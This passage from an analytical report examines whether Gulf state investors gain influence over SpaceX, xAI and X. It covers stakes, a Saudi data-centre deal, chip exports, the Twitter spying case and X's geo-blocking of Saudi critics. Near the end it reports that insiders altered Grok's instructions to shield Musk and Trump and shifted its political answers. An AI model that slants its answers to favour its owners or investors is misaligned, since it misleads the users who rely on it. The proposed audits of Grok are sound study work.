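- AM FIG Cayman Limited, a company with an address in Doha, invested about $10 million in 2020. Its owners are unknown.

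The records don't show whether Bracket was investing for the royal family or for another client, and Bracket did not respond to ProPublica. Some Tomales Bay funds may also have owned shares in other companies, so this money may not all have gone into SpaceX.

These sums are small, but SpaceX was worth much less then. At its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $48 million would have bought about 0.14 per cent of the company, before later share issues reduced the percentage. A private firm that is rarely mentioned in the debate about Gulf money may therefore have brought more of SpaceX into Qatari-linked hands than the roughly 0.06 per cent that came through QIA's Twitter investment.

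Neither Qatari-linked investment comes close to 5 per cent of a class of stock, so SpaceX would not have had to list either one as a large foreign holding even if it had known whose money it was.

The court records also contain some of the best evidence of what a small investor might be offered. In 2021 Kahlon told a Shanghai company that if it invested through him, it would get quarterly updates on SpaceX's business development, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview Johnsen. The company sent $50 million. ProPublica reported earlier that SpaceX had the deal cancelled when the plan became public.

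A lawyer for Tomales Bay said that its investors had received only fund accounts, including quarterly valuations, and no sensitive information about SpaceX. He added that most, if not all, of those on the list were not citizens of China, Russia or any other adversary, and that some did not live at the addresses shown. His statement could be true despite the 2021 pitch, because Kahlon may have promised more than he delivered. The pitch still weakens the assumption that only large investors get access. There is no evidence that Kahlon made Bracket the same offer.

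Kahlon testified that SpaceX had Chinese investors "directly on the cap table", meaning that they were listed as shareholders rather than investing through middlemen, but he didn't name them or give the size of their stakes. Other testimony indicated that SpaceX accepted Chinese money as long as it came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore centre. In 2025 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the company's "potential obfuscation", but it is unclear whether the Pentagon did anything.

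### Chinese buyers shut out, Gulf buyers let in

SpaceX had become much stricter about Chinese money by the time it went public. It reportedly excluded buyers from mainland China and Hong Kong from its offering, in which Gulf funds placed large orders. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) linked such exclusions to Washington's efforts to keep AI out of China's reach.

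No law required SpaceX to make this distinction. The United States heavily regulates Chinese investment in military contractors but does not ban it, and the FOCI rules contain no list of forbidden countries. The company seems to have based the distinction on what its government customers would tolerate. Johnsen testified that SpaceX had no formal policy on money from adversary countries, but that he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean investors because they could make it "more challenging to win government contracts". His list did not include Qatar, Oman, Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

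Johnsen's reasoning is sensible for a contractor, and the FOCI factors partly support it, since officials can treat a security partner more leniently than an adversary. But the reasoning shows only that SpaceX expects Gulf money to cause it little trouble in Washington. Neither Johnsen's list nor the ban on Chinese buyers shows whether a Gulf investor could pass on what it learned.

Washington Technology noted that SpaceX has also warned that foreign governments may avoid its products because they see the company as too close to the US military. Gulf governments have still bought its stock.

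The ban on Chinese buyers covered only the initial sale. Once the shares were trading on the Nasdaq, SpaceX could no longer choose who bought them, and it now knows less about its smaller shareholders than it did as a private company. A Gulf fund would not need SpaceX's permission to buy more ordinary shares, but it would need SpaceX's agreement for a board seat, a private briefing or a data-centre contract, and SpaceX would have to declare those arrangements to the Pentagon.

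## Leverage through data centres, chips and future money

A government can have influence over SpaceX without owning shares in it, for instance by hosting the company's computers or being the most likely source of its next few billion dollars. HUMAIN wants to do both, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, is open about combining them. Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, quotes him as saying, "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen."

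Amin was describing a planned venture fund of $10 billion or more that will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom. HUMAIN's dealings with xAI followed a similar pattern. The companies announced a data-centre partnership in November 2025, and HUMAIN bought its $3 billion of stock about two months later. The purchase "builds on" the partnership, according to the company statement in Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN invests $3 billion in xAI Series E round*. That wording connects the two deals but doesn't show that either was a condition of the other.

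### The agreement with HUMAIN

Musk announced the data centre on 19 November 2025 at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, where President Trump and the Saudi crown prince also spoke. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) calls the deal a "framework agreement" with both HUMAIN and the kingdom, under which they will together "design, build, and operate" data centres. It gives no size, price, location, owner or opening date. HUMAIN said the main site would have at least 500 megawatts of capacity and would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. Musk said the first phase is only 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

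A framework agreement usually records what the parties intend and leaves the binding terms to later contracts, so the 500 megawatts is best read as an ambition. If the companies build all of it, the site's capacity would equal more than a third of the 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX's AI business had in mid-2026. The first phase would equal less than 4 per cent of that total.

Accounts of the ownership differ. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) says xAI is developing the site with HUMAIN, while Fortune (2025) describes it as a data centre built for xAI. Most likely, HUMAIN owns the chips and xAI rents them. HUMAIN had already announced the first cluster, of about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, before xAI joined it. Martin reported that HUMAIN also borrows against its customers' long-term contracts, as a landlord borrows against leases.

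The deal also covers Grok, which xAI promised to deploy across Saudi Arabia as a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private entity. This makes the Saudi state a large potential customer, and a customer can ask for things that a small shareholder can't, such as a version of Grok that avoids criticising the royal family. The announcement doesn't mention content rules, and there is no public evidence that the Saudis have asked for any.

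### What HUMAIN has built so far

A year later, there was no public sign of a finished xAI site. The target was ambitious, since Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*).

HUMAIN's large projects are mostly at an early stage. MEED reported that HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt started work in September on 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, due to be ready in 2028, at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. In October, HUMAIN was still seeking a builder for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The first customer for its campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, is the cloud company Nebius, not xAI, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

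The best candidate for xAI's first phase is a plan that HUMAIN announced with Nvidia in October. It covers 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that HUMAIN expected to start installing the chips before the end of the year.

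Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts. The first cluster would need roughly that much, since the October plan works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, or about 56 megawatts for 18,000 chips. But HUMAIN also works with Amazon and other American companies, so the similar size isn't enough to show that the cluster is for xAI.

SpaceX doesn't seem to need Saudi Arabia to get computing power quickly. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of its Colossus data centre in Memphis online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. It also has enough capacity to lease some to Anthropic and Google. A Saudi site is more likely to appeal because of price, since Amin says HUMAIN's computing costs about 30 per cent less than computing elsewhere. The ability to withdraw a discount would give the kingdom much less leverage than control of a data centre SpaceX couldn't replace.

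### What a host government could do

If xAI does move into a Saudi data centre, the state could put pressure on it in several ways.

| Action | How it would work | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The energy ministry has promised HUMAIN 16 gigawatts, and a state fund is lending it money for grid connections | SpaceX could move work to its American sites, and HUMAIN's other customers would lose confidence |
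| Seize the machines | Easy if HUMAIN already owns them | Washington could stop further chip sales |
| Demand user data | Saudi authorities can make legal demands for data held in the kingdom | xAI could store other countries' data elsewhere |
| Copy the model's weights | The machines need a copy of the weights to run Grok | Encryption, tight control of access, or keeping the best models in the United States |

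Copying the weights would do the most lasting damage, because xAI couldn't make them secret again. The risk depends on which models xAI sends to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN said the first cluster would help train future versions of Grok as well as run existing ones, which could put unreleased weights there. Modern chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, but an operator with physical access to the machines has a better chance of defeating such protections than an outside hacker. xAI has not published its security terms with HUMAIN.

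US law restricts the export of advanced chips more tightly than the export of model weights. Companies need the Commerce Department's permission to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. The department dropped its rule on model weights in 2025, and no general licensing rule now appears to cover sending Grok's weights there, although the department could still require SpaceX specifically to get a licence. CFIUS has no power over an ordinary hosting contract, but SpaceX would have to declare one to the Pentagon.

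The kingdom would also have something to lose. If its ministries come to rely on Grok, SpaceX could withdraw the service, or Washington could order it to. HUMAIN's finances depend on American technology companies trusting it with their work, and it could lose those customers after a single seizure. These risks strongly deter open confrontation but do less to deter secret copying, which xAI might never detect.

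The 2026 attacks on American data centres in the region came from Iran, not the host governments. In early March drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock reported that Amazon moved its customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". If xAI treats its Saudi site as one of several, it could probably cope with a power cut there by moving work elsewhere too.

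HUMAIN has responded by strengthening the defences around its data centres, which it has spread across the country. Amin told the news site Semafor that demand had not slowed. He has an interest in saying so, but the October deals suggest that customers are still signing. The war could also give SpaceX a new reason to care about Saudi security. A company with thousands of chips near Riyadh would want the United States to keep defending the city, even if no Saudi official asked it to lobby for that.

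### Who controls the chips

Washington has more leverage over the Gulf's chip supply than the Gulf has over xAI. But because xAI is planning a data centre in Saudi Arabia, it now also has an interest in the kingdom's access to American chips.

Uncertainty over that access had held up the agreement with HUMAIN, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. Around the time of the announcement, the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42, SceneNow reported. The first xAI cluster would fit within that limit, but the full 500-megawatt data centre would hold about 160,000 chips at the ratio of chips to power in HUMAIN's October plan.

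HUMAIN had also announced plans with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips in Riyadh. If American permits remain scarce, HUMAIN will have to decide which customers get chips first. That would give it some leverage over xAI, but only while xAI wants to expand in Saudi Arabia.

The governments have not published the full terms of their AI partnership. Amin says that HUMAIN can't let Chinese frontier labs train models on its machines, though it may run Chinese open-source models for customers. He also says the partnership gives HUMAIN all the chips it needs. No public document confirms this, and Saudi Arabia still lacks the A:5 export status that the UAE has. According to Hancock, that status lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 unless it changes its structure.

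The Emirati chips matter less to xAI. They are going into a campus that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others, and Hancock doesn't list xAI among the partners. The UAE's MGX owns shares in xAI, but the country's main computing project is with one of xAI's competitors.

There is good evidence of a general link between Gulf investment and the chip licences. David Sacks said in 2025 that the Gulf chip deals required matching investments in the United States. Mohammed Soliman, whom Hancock quotes, thinks HUMAIN and G42 are now seeking outside investors, possibly including American majority owners, partly to keep their access to chips.

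The evidence that buying xAI stock helped HUMAIN get its authorisation is much weaker. HUMAIN got the authorisation in November and bought the shares around January, so the purchase could have helped only if it had been promised earlier, and no such promise has been published. G42 received the same kind of authorisation, and Saudi Arabia had reasons to want xAI shares that were unrelated to chips. The reported delay fits a simpler explanation, that HUMAIN needed the chips before it could offer xAI a data centre.

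The arrangement gives SpaceX a commercial reason to support more chip exports to HUMAIN. Musk has unusually good access to the Trump administration, so a foreign government would benefit from having him argue its case, and it wouldn't have to ask him to. Officials can refuse the chips under export controls, but those controls don't stop an American company from lobbying for a foreign partner with the same interests.

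### What Gulf money was worth to xAI

Amodei warned in his 2025 memo that investors can gain soft power through the promise of future funding. That promise was valuable to xAI when HUMAIN bought in. The AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, four times its 2024 loss.

Gulf investors were important to xAI, but a rough estimate suggests they probably supplied well under half of its equity. xAI raised about $39.4 billion in its Series B to E rounds, including $800 million from Kingdom Holding and $3 billion from HUMAIN, so the documented Gulf share is about 10 per cent. If QIA, OIA and MGX together put in another $4 billion, the share would be about 20 per cent. These figures exclude loans and earlier investments in Twitter.

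HUMAIN's $3 billion was also small compared with the AI business's capital spending. It would have covered 86 days of that spending at the 2025 rate, or 35 days at the rate of early 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, AI capital spending had reached $16.4 billion in three months, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), and $3 billion would have covered only 17 days.

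### After the listing

SpaceX's June listing raised about $75 billion, 25 times what HUMAIN had invested. The company ended that month with $100 billion in cash and investments and also sold its first senior notes, worth $25 billion, according to the broker XTB. It made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

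The listing therefore greatly reduced the leverage of any one funder. Even if PIF bought $5 billion of shares, the top of the reported range, it supplied less than 7 per cent of the money raised. If a Gulf fund threatened to skip SpaceX's next fundraising, the company could now seek the money from other investors in the stock and bond markets.

SpaceX will still need a lot of money. It spent $19.6 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter, so $100 billion would last about five quarters at that rate if the company had no other income. Gerut reported that analysts expect its annual capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Gulf funds could become important lenders. CFIUS has little power over ordinary loans, although SpaceX has to report foreign debts to the Pentagon.

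For now, SpaceX may depend more on a competitor than on any Gulf state. Anthropic is paying SpaceX about $15 billion a year for computing until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. HUMAIN's investment equals less than two and a half months of those payments. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of the AI segment's revenue. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, SpaceWar reported.

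Fortune (2026) reported that by early August SpaceX's shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak. Gulf money would matter more if they fell further, because a fund willing to buy several billion dollars of new stock could then ask for a lot in return.

But a slump would also hurt PIF, whose holding lost about $3.1 billion between the end of June and the end of September. PIF therefore has a strong reason to help the company through a crisis, though it might ask for something in return, such as more computing work for HUMAIN.

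The Gulf also has less money to spare than the largest announcements suggest. PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money, according to an adviser Hancock quotes. HUMAIN is seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund, plans to list its shares by 2029 and has a $3 billion partnership with the American investment firm Blackstone. In November it turned to a Saudi state infrastructure fund for loans of up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). More than half of that is for grid connections, and the chip loan covers only 25 megawatts.

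It is hard to tell how much the Iran war contributed to this. The adviser describes a policy of financial discipline and doesn't blame the war. The war also didn't stop Gulf funds from investing abroad. PIF reportedly placed its order for SpaceX shares after the war began, and Amin said in September that HUMAIN's venture fund might be even larger than planned. The kingdom seems to be spending more carefully, which could make it more insistent on getting data-centre customers or jobs in return.

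### Starlink and Musk's other business in the Gulf

Satellite internet gives Gulf governments another way to reward or punish Musk. Starlink needs permission to use radio frequencies in each country it serves, and a government can delay or withdraw that permission. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Riyadh, Musk thanked Saudi Arabia for approving Starlink for ships and aircraft. State-owned Qatar Airways has fitted Starlink to its planes.

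Starlink is very important to SpaceX. The segment that includes it earned $2.37 billion of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $2.79 billion for the whole company. But Starlink served 164 countries, territories and other markets by March 2026, so SpaceX could probably lose the Gulf ones without much financial damage. Gulf governments would lose a service that is especially useful when war threatens cables and phone masts.

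The timing of Saudi Arabia's Starlink approval doesn't suggest a trade for xAI shares, because HUMAIN was just launching in May 2025 and didn't buy its stake until about eight months later. US anti-bribery law bars SpaceX from paying a foreign official for a licence, but no US rule stops a Gulf regulator from favouring Starlink because its government wants Musk's goodwill.

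## Whether state shareholders have steered companies

No public evidence shows that a Gulf shareholder has changed a decision at xAI, X or SpaceX, but few outsiders have been in a position to find any. The best indirect evidence comes from research on sovereign funds at other companies and from Twitter before Musk bought it, when Saudi Arabia obtained private data about its critics from inside the company.

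### Research on sovereign funds as shareholders

Economists usually study this question through share prices. They measure how far a company's shares move when a fund announces a purchase, then subtract the move expected from the wider market's performance. The remainder, called the abnormal return, roughly measures how much good or harm traders expect from the new owner.

Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, found that a company's share price rises less when a sovereign fund buys a stake than when a private investor does. In a working-paper version, they compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial institutions between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose on the news in both groups, but by about 2.67 percentage points less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, sales growth and return on assets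 (profit relative to what the company owns) declined at the companies the funds had bought into.

The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat. This result looks most like steering, since a director can push a company towards a government's goals. But a fund can also hurt a company by doing too little. Private investors with large stakes often press managers to perform, while passive sovereign funds may "help to entrench underperforming management teams", according to research quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *When (and Where) Activist Investing Goes Wrong*. The working paper also found no long-term difference in share-price performance, so any damage was either modest or already reflected in the share price.

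Norway's fund was an exception, with no negative effects, so Fotak argued that governments should judge sovereign funds one by one (University at Buffalo, 2015). That doesn't help the Gulf funds much, because *Taming Leviathan*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found a deeper discount for funds from non-democratic countries. The paper took the discount as a sign that traders fear political interference, but traders' fears are only indirect evidence of what the funds do.

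Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, found that share prices rose when sovereign funds bought stakes and fell when they sold. The gain grew with the size of the stake up to a point, then shrank. Their explanation is that a larger owner watches managers more closely and lobbies for the company, but can also take value out of it. They also found signs that the funds were monitoring or influencing slightly more than half of the companies they invested in. Critics of the Gulf stakes could fairly cite this against the idea that sovereign funds are always passive, although it includes the ordinary monitoring that any big shareholder might do.

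Other results are more favourable to the funds. *Sovereign wealth funds*, which covers holdings in 8,000 companies in 58 countries from 2002 to 2007, found higher valuations and better operating performance in companies where the funds owned more. After a large purchase, companies also raised more capital and expanded abroad. A later paper, *The corporate governance consequences*, calls the evidence on company value mixed, which seems right.

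*The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (Sojli and Wah Tham, 2011), which may be the study most relevant to xAI, examined sovereign funds' investments in American companies. In the long run, the companies' market value rose relative to their assets, and it rose more for companies that received more government-related contracts from the fund's home country. HUMAIN's dealings with xAI similarly combined a share purchase with Saudi business for Grok. The study doesn't show that any company gave something up in return.

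These findings apply only partly to SpaceX. The board-seat result has little bearing there, because Musk controls the votes and no Gulf investor has a known seat. Passive funds can do little to entrench Musk as chief executive, since nobody else could remove him. Government contracts can still matter, because their value to the company doesn't depend on who controls the votes.

The research also relies on measures such as return on assets, which are the wrong ones for most of this debate. A company could block a dissident's account or hand over private messages without any visible effect on its returns.

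### The Saudi agents at Twitter

In 2013 Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo to manage its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. The job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data, according to Collins's (2026) preview of Abouammo's Supreme Court case. The Center Square reports that he received $300,000 and passed confidential information about Saudi dissidents to a high-level Saudi official, who used it to help track them.

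In a 2019 criminal complaint, federal prosecutors also accused Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him.

Saudi Arabia had also openly asked Twitter for user information. Twitter's transparency report from early 2015 counted 31 Saudi requests, and the company produced "some information" in 6 per cent of them, or about two, according to Global Voices' *Twitter's Transparency Report* (2015). Saudi officials recruited Twitter employees, who gave them information that the company's lawyers would not.

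A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In 2024 the federal appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). He left prison in June 2025.

On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Abouammo on the narrow question of where he could be charged over a fake invoice. He had given the invoice to FBI agents who questioned him at home in Seattle, to pass off the Saudi payment as consulting income. Prosecutors charged him in California, but the court held that they should have done so where he made the invoice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The justices sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling left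 in place his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

Dissidents also sued Twitter. Federal judges in California dismissed cases by Omar Abdulaziz, a friend of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and by Ali al-Ahmed, a Saudi critic living in the United States. In 2023 Areej al-Sadhan, whose brother is in a Saudi prison over a satirical account, brought a broader case alleging that Twitter had helped the kingdom, or ignored what it was doing, partly to stay close to a major Saudi investor. This is the most direct claim that the shareholding influenced Twitter's conduct, but no court is known to have upheld it.

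### Whether the prince's shares played a part

Prince Alwaleed was invested in Twitter throughout the spying, but no public evidence connects his investment to it. The known facts of the criminal case involve an official, cash and employees with access to a database, and a government with no stake in Twitter could have made Abouammo the same offer.

Twitter's behaviour at the time also suggests that it was not taking direction from its Saudi shareholder. It refused nearly all of the kingdom's formal requests for data. According to *Saudi Arabia*, a page by the Australian think tank ASPI, Twitter published a network of fake accounts in February 2020 and attributed it to Saudi Arabia. Many of the accounts in these campaigns had attacked Qatar's government and royal family during the Saudi-led blockade of Qatar. Saudi and Qatari state funds have since both invested in Musk's companies, and the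 interests of Gulf investors can conflict.

The prince couldn't control who owned Twitter either. He criticised Musk's takeover plan before joining it (The Nation, 2025), and the takeover went ahead.

His stake may still have helped informally, perhaps through introductions. But if the shares had given Riyadh real access, paying a manager $300,000 would have been an odd risk. The stronger lesson for SpaceX is that a Saudi data centre would put more people with access to xAI's systems within easy reach of Saudi recruiters, even if PIF and HUMAIN sold every share.

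### X and the Saudi blocking orders

The most plausible case of favourable treatment since Musk's takeover came in 2026, when Saudi prosecutors ordered X to hide exiled critics' accounts inside the kingdom (geo-blocking). The order gave the company 48 hours and allowed no appeal, according to SANAD's *X notifies several opposition activist accounts of official requests to block them*. X told the account holders about the request in late May but took no action then, and on 13 July it began to comply.

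By early August X had blocked at least 65 accounts, according to *X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts* (2026) by ALQST, a Saudi human-rights group whose own account was among those blocked. By November the total had reached at least 100, including accounts of American citizens, according to *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (McTighe, 2026). Omar Abdulaziz, who had sued Twitter over the spying, was also among the exiles platforms had blocked.

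X's decision to give in is unlikely to be linked to PIF's reported order for billions of dollars of stock in SpaceX's listing a month earlier, for two reasons.

Other platforms also restricted accounts for Saudi authorities, some of them sooner than X. Meta had started by 30 April, while X still had not complied on 20 May, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026). McTighe reports that, by Meta's own disclosures, it acted on all 327 accounts and pages that Saudi authorities named this year and removed 128 of them. YouTube and Snapchat also restricted Saudi critics. Meta isn't a perfect comparison, since Gulf funds have owned its stock at times, and TikTok is a worse one because MGX owns part of its American business. Still, if Saudi shareholdings had led X to give Saudi Arabia special treatment, one would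 expect X to have complied sooner than Meta.

The timing also makes a trade less likely. Saudi leverage over SpaceX was probably greatest just before the listing, when the company was looking for large orders. X held out during those weeks and gave way after SpaceX had the money. A private promise to comply later would also fit these dates, but there is no public sign of one. ALQST points to a simpler influence on all the platforms, which is tighter control over information across the Gulf since the war with Iran began in February.

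The blocking still departed from Twitter's old practice. By the end of 2021, Twitter had withheld content at governments' request in 24 countries, and Saudi Arabia was not among them, according to X's *Removal Requests* (2022). The UAE had just joined the list. Its telecoms regulator had reported 2,851 accounts over illegal sexual services, and Twitter acted against 2,335, mostly for breaking Twitter's own rules on spam and illegal goods. The company generally left political speech alone then. The prince held Twitter shares both then and in 2026, so his stake alone can't explain the change.

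### How X treats governments that own no shares

X has become more willing to obey governments in general. Twitter acted on 51 per cent of legal demands to remove content in the second half of 2021. X acted on 82 per cent in the second half of 2024, according to its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*, which appears to be the latest global report. The requests may have been counted slightly differently in the two periods, but the difference is large.

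| Source of removal requests, July to December 2024 | Requests | Share X acted on |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3,831 | 90% |
| South Korea | 1,835 | 90% |
| Turkey | 11,107 | 86% |
| Japan | 69,186 | 84% |
| All other countries, including the Gulf states | 11,047 | 63% |

None of the governments listed by name is known to have owned part of X at the time, yet X granted most of their requests. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X* reports that X granted 68 per cent of Turkey's requests in the first half of the year. That rate later rose.

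The Gulf states are in the group with the lowest rate, but the group's combined figure is little guide to how X treated them. X could have granted all of Saudi Arabia's requests or none of them. The figures for requests for users' private information have the same problem. X disclosed something in 31 per cent of cases from "all others", compared with 79 per cent for the United States. The published figures therefore can't be used to compare Gulf states that have a stake with similar states that don't, which would be the best test for favouritism.

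X's response to government demands looks more like Musk choosing which ones to fight than like a company rewarding its shareholders. X fought removal orders in two democracies, Brazil and Australia, as Social Media Today notes, but obeyed Saudi prosecutors. It has also reportedly complied with Turkish demands made outside normal court proceedings, which journalists' organisations complained about in October 2026, according to The News International's *X faces pressure to reject Turkey's broad requests to block accounts* (2026).

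### Grok's answers

People inside xAI have steered Grok. In February 2025 users discovered that someone had changed its instructions so that it would not name Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The New York Times later analysed thousands of Grok's replies and found that its political answers shifted after Musk intervened (reported in eWeek, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*).

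There is no comparable finding about Gulf governments, but no published audit appears to have tested how Grok answers questions about the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE or Oman. The lack of a finding therefore doesn't show that Grok's answers about them are unbiased.

It would be fairly easy to test whether Grok is evasive about Saudi Arabia in Arabic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked a range of models about political figures in several languages and counted refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. But Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, though none of them is an Arab company's model, so evasiveness from Grok in Arabic might reflect poor training data rather than investor influence. The paper also found that some apparent refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person.

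*@GrokSet* (2026) collects Grok's past public replies on X, which could show whether Grok's tone towards a government changed after a funding round. In one reply, Grok wrote that X had blocked 126 accounts in Turkey in February 2025, "including opposition voices". This is a single example, and Turkey has no known stake in xAI, but it shows Grok discussing its owner's compliance with a censorship order.

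### What influence would look like, and who could see it

Favouritism at X would show up as different responses to similar requests. Suppose Saudi Arabia and Egypt each asked X to hide an exiled critic, under similar laws, and X agreed only to the Saudi request. A few dozen such pairs would be strong evidence, especially if the difference began after a Gulf investment. Only X has the full records needed to check this. Its policy is to send affected users a copy of the request unless the law forbids it. Human-rights groups could pool those copies, but they would mostly learn about requests that X granted.

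Researchers could ask Grok the same questions about Gulf rulers and comparable rulers elsewhere, in Arabic and English, from inside and outside Saudi Arabia. They should include questions about Qatar, since a model shaped to please the Saudi government might treat Qatar differently. This would test only the public version. If xAI builds a separate Grok for Saudi ministries, only xAI, HUMAIN and the Saudi government might be able to see its instructions.

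Misuse of private data is much harder to detect. A Saudi prosecution that identified an anonymous user might suggest a leak, but police can also unmask people through informers, hacked phones or careless posts. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi to death solely for his activity on social media, according to PEN America's *X must ensure safety of users*. Courts later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison. The case shows how serious a leak could be for a user, but it isn't evidence that X supplied any data. Only X's security staff, who can see which employees open which accounts, or investigators with a warrant could establish whether it did.

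Commercial favours would show up in contracts. HUMAIN advertises cheap computing, so a SpaceX contract to rent HUMAIN's machines at well above the market price would need explaining. SpaceX's finance staff and auditors would see the price, and Pentagon officials might know the contract exists. Ordinary shareholders probably would not know about the contract or its price unless it was large enough for SpaceX to disclose.
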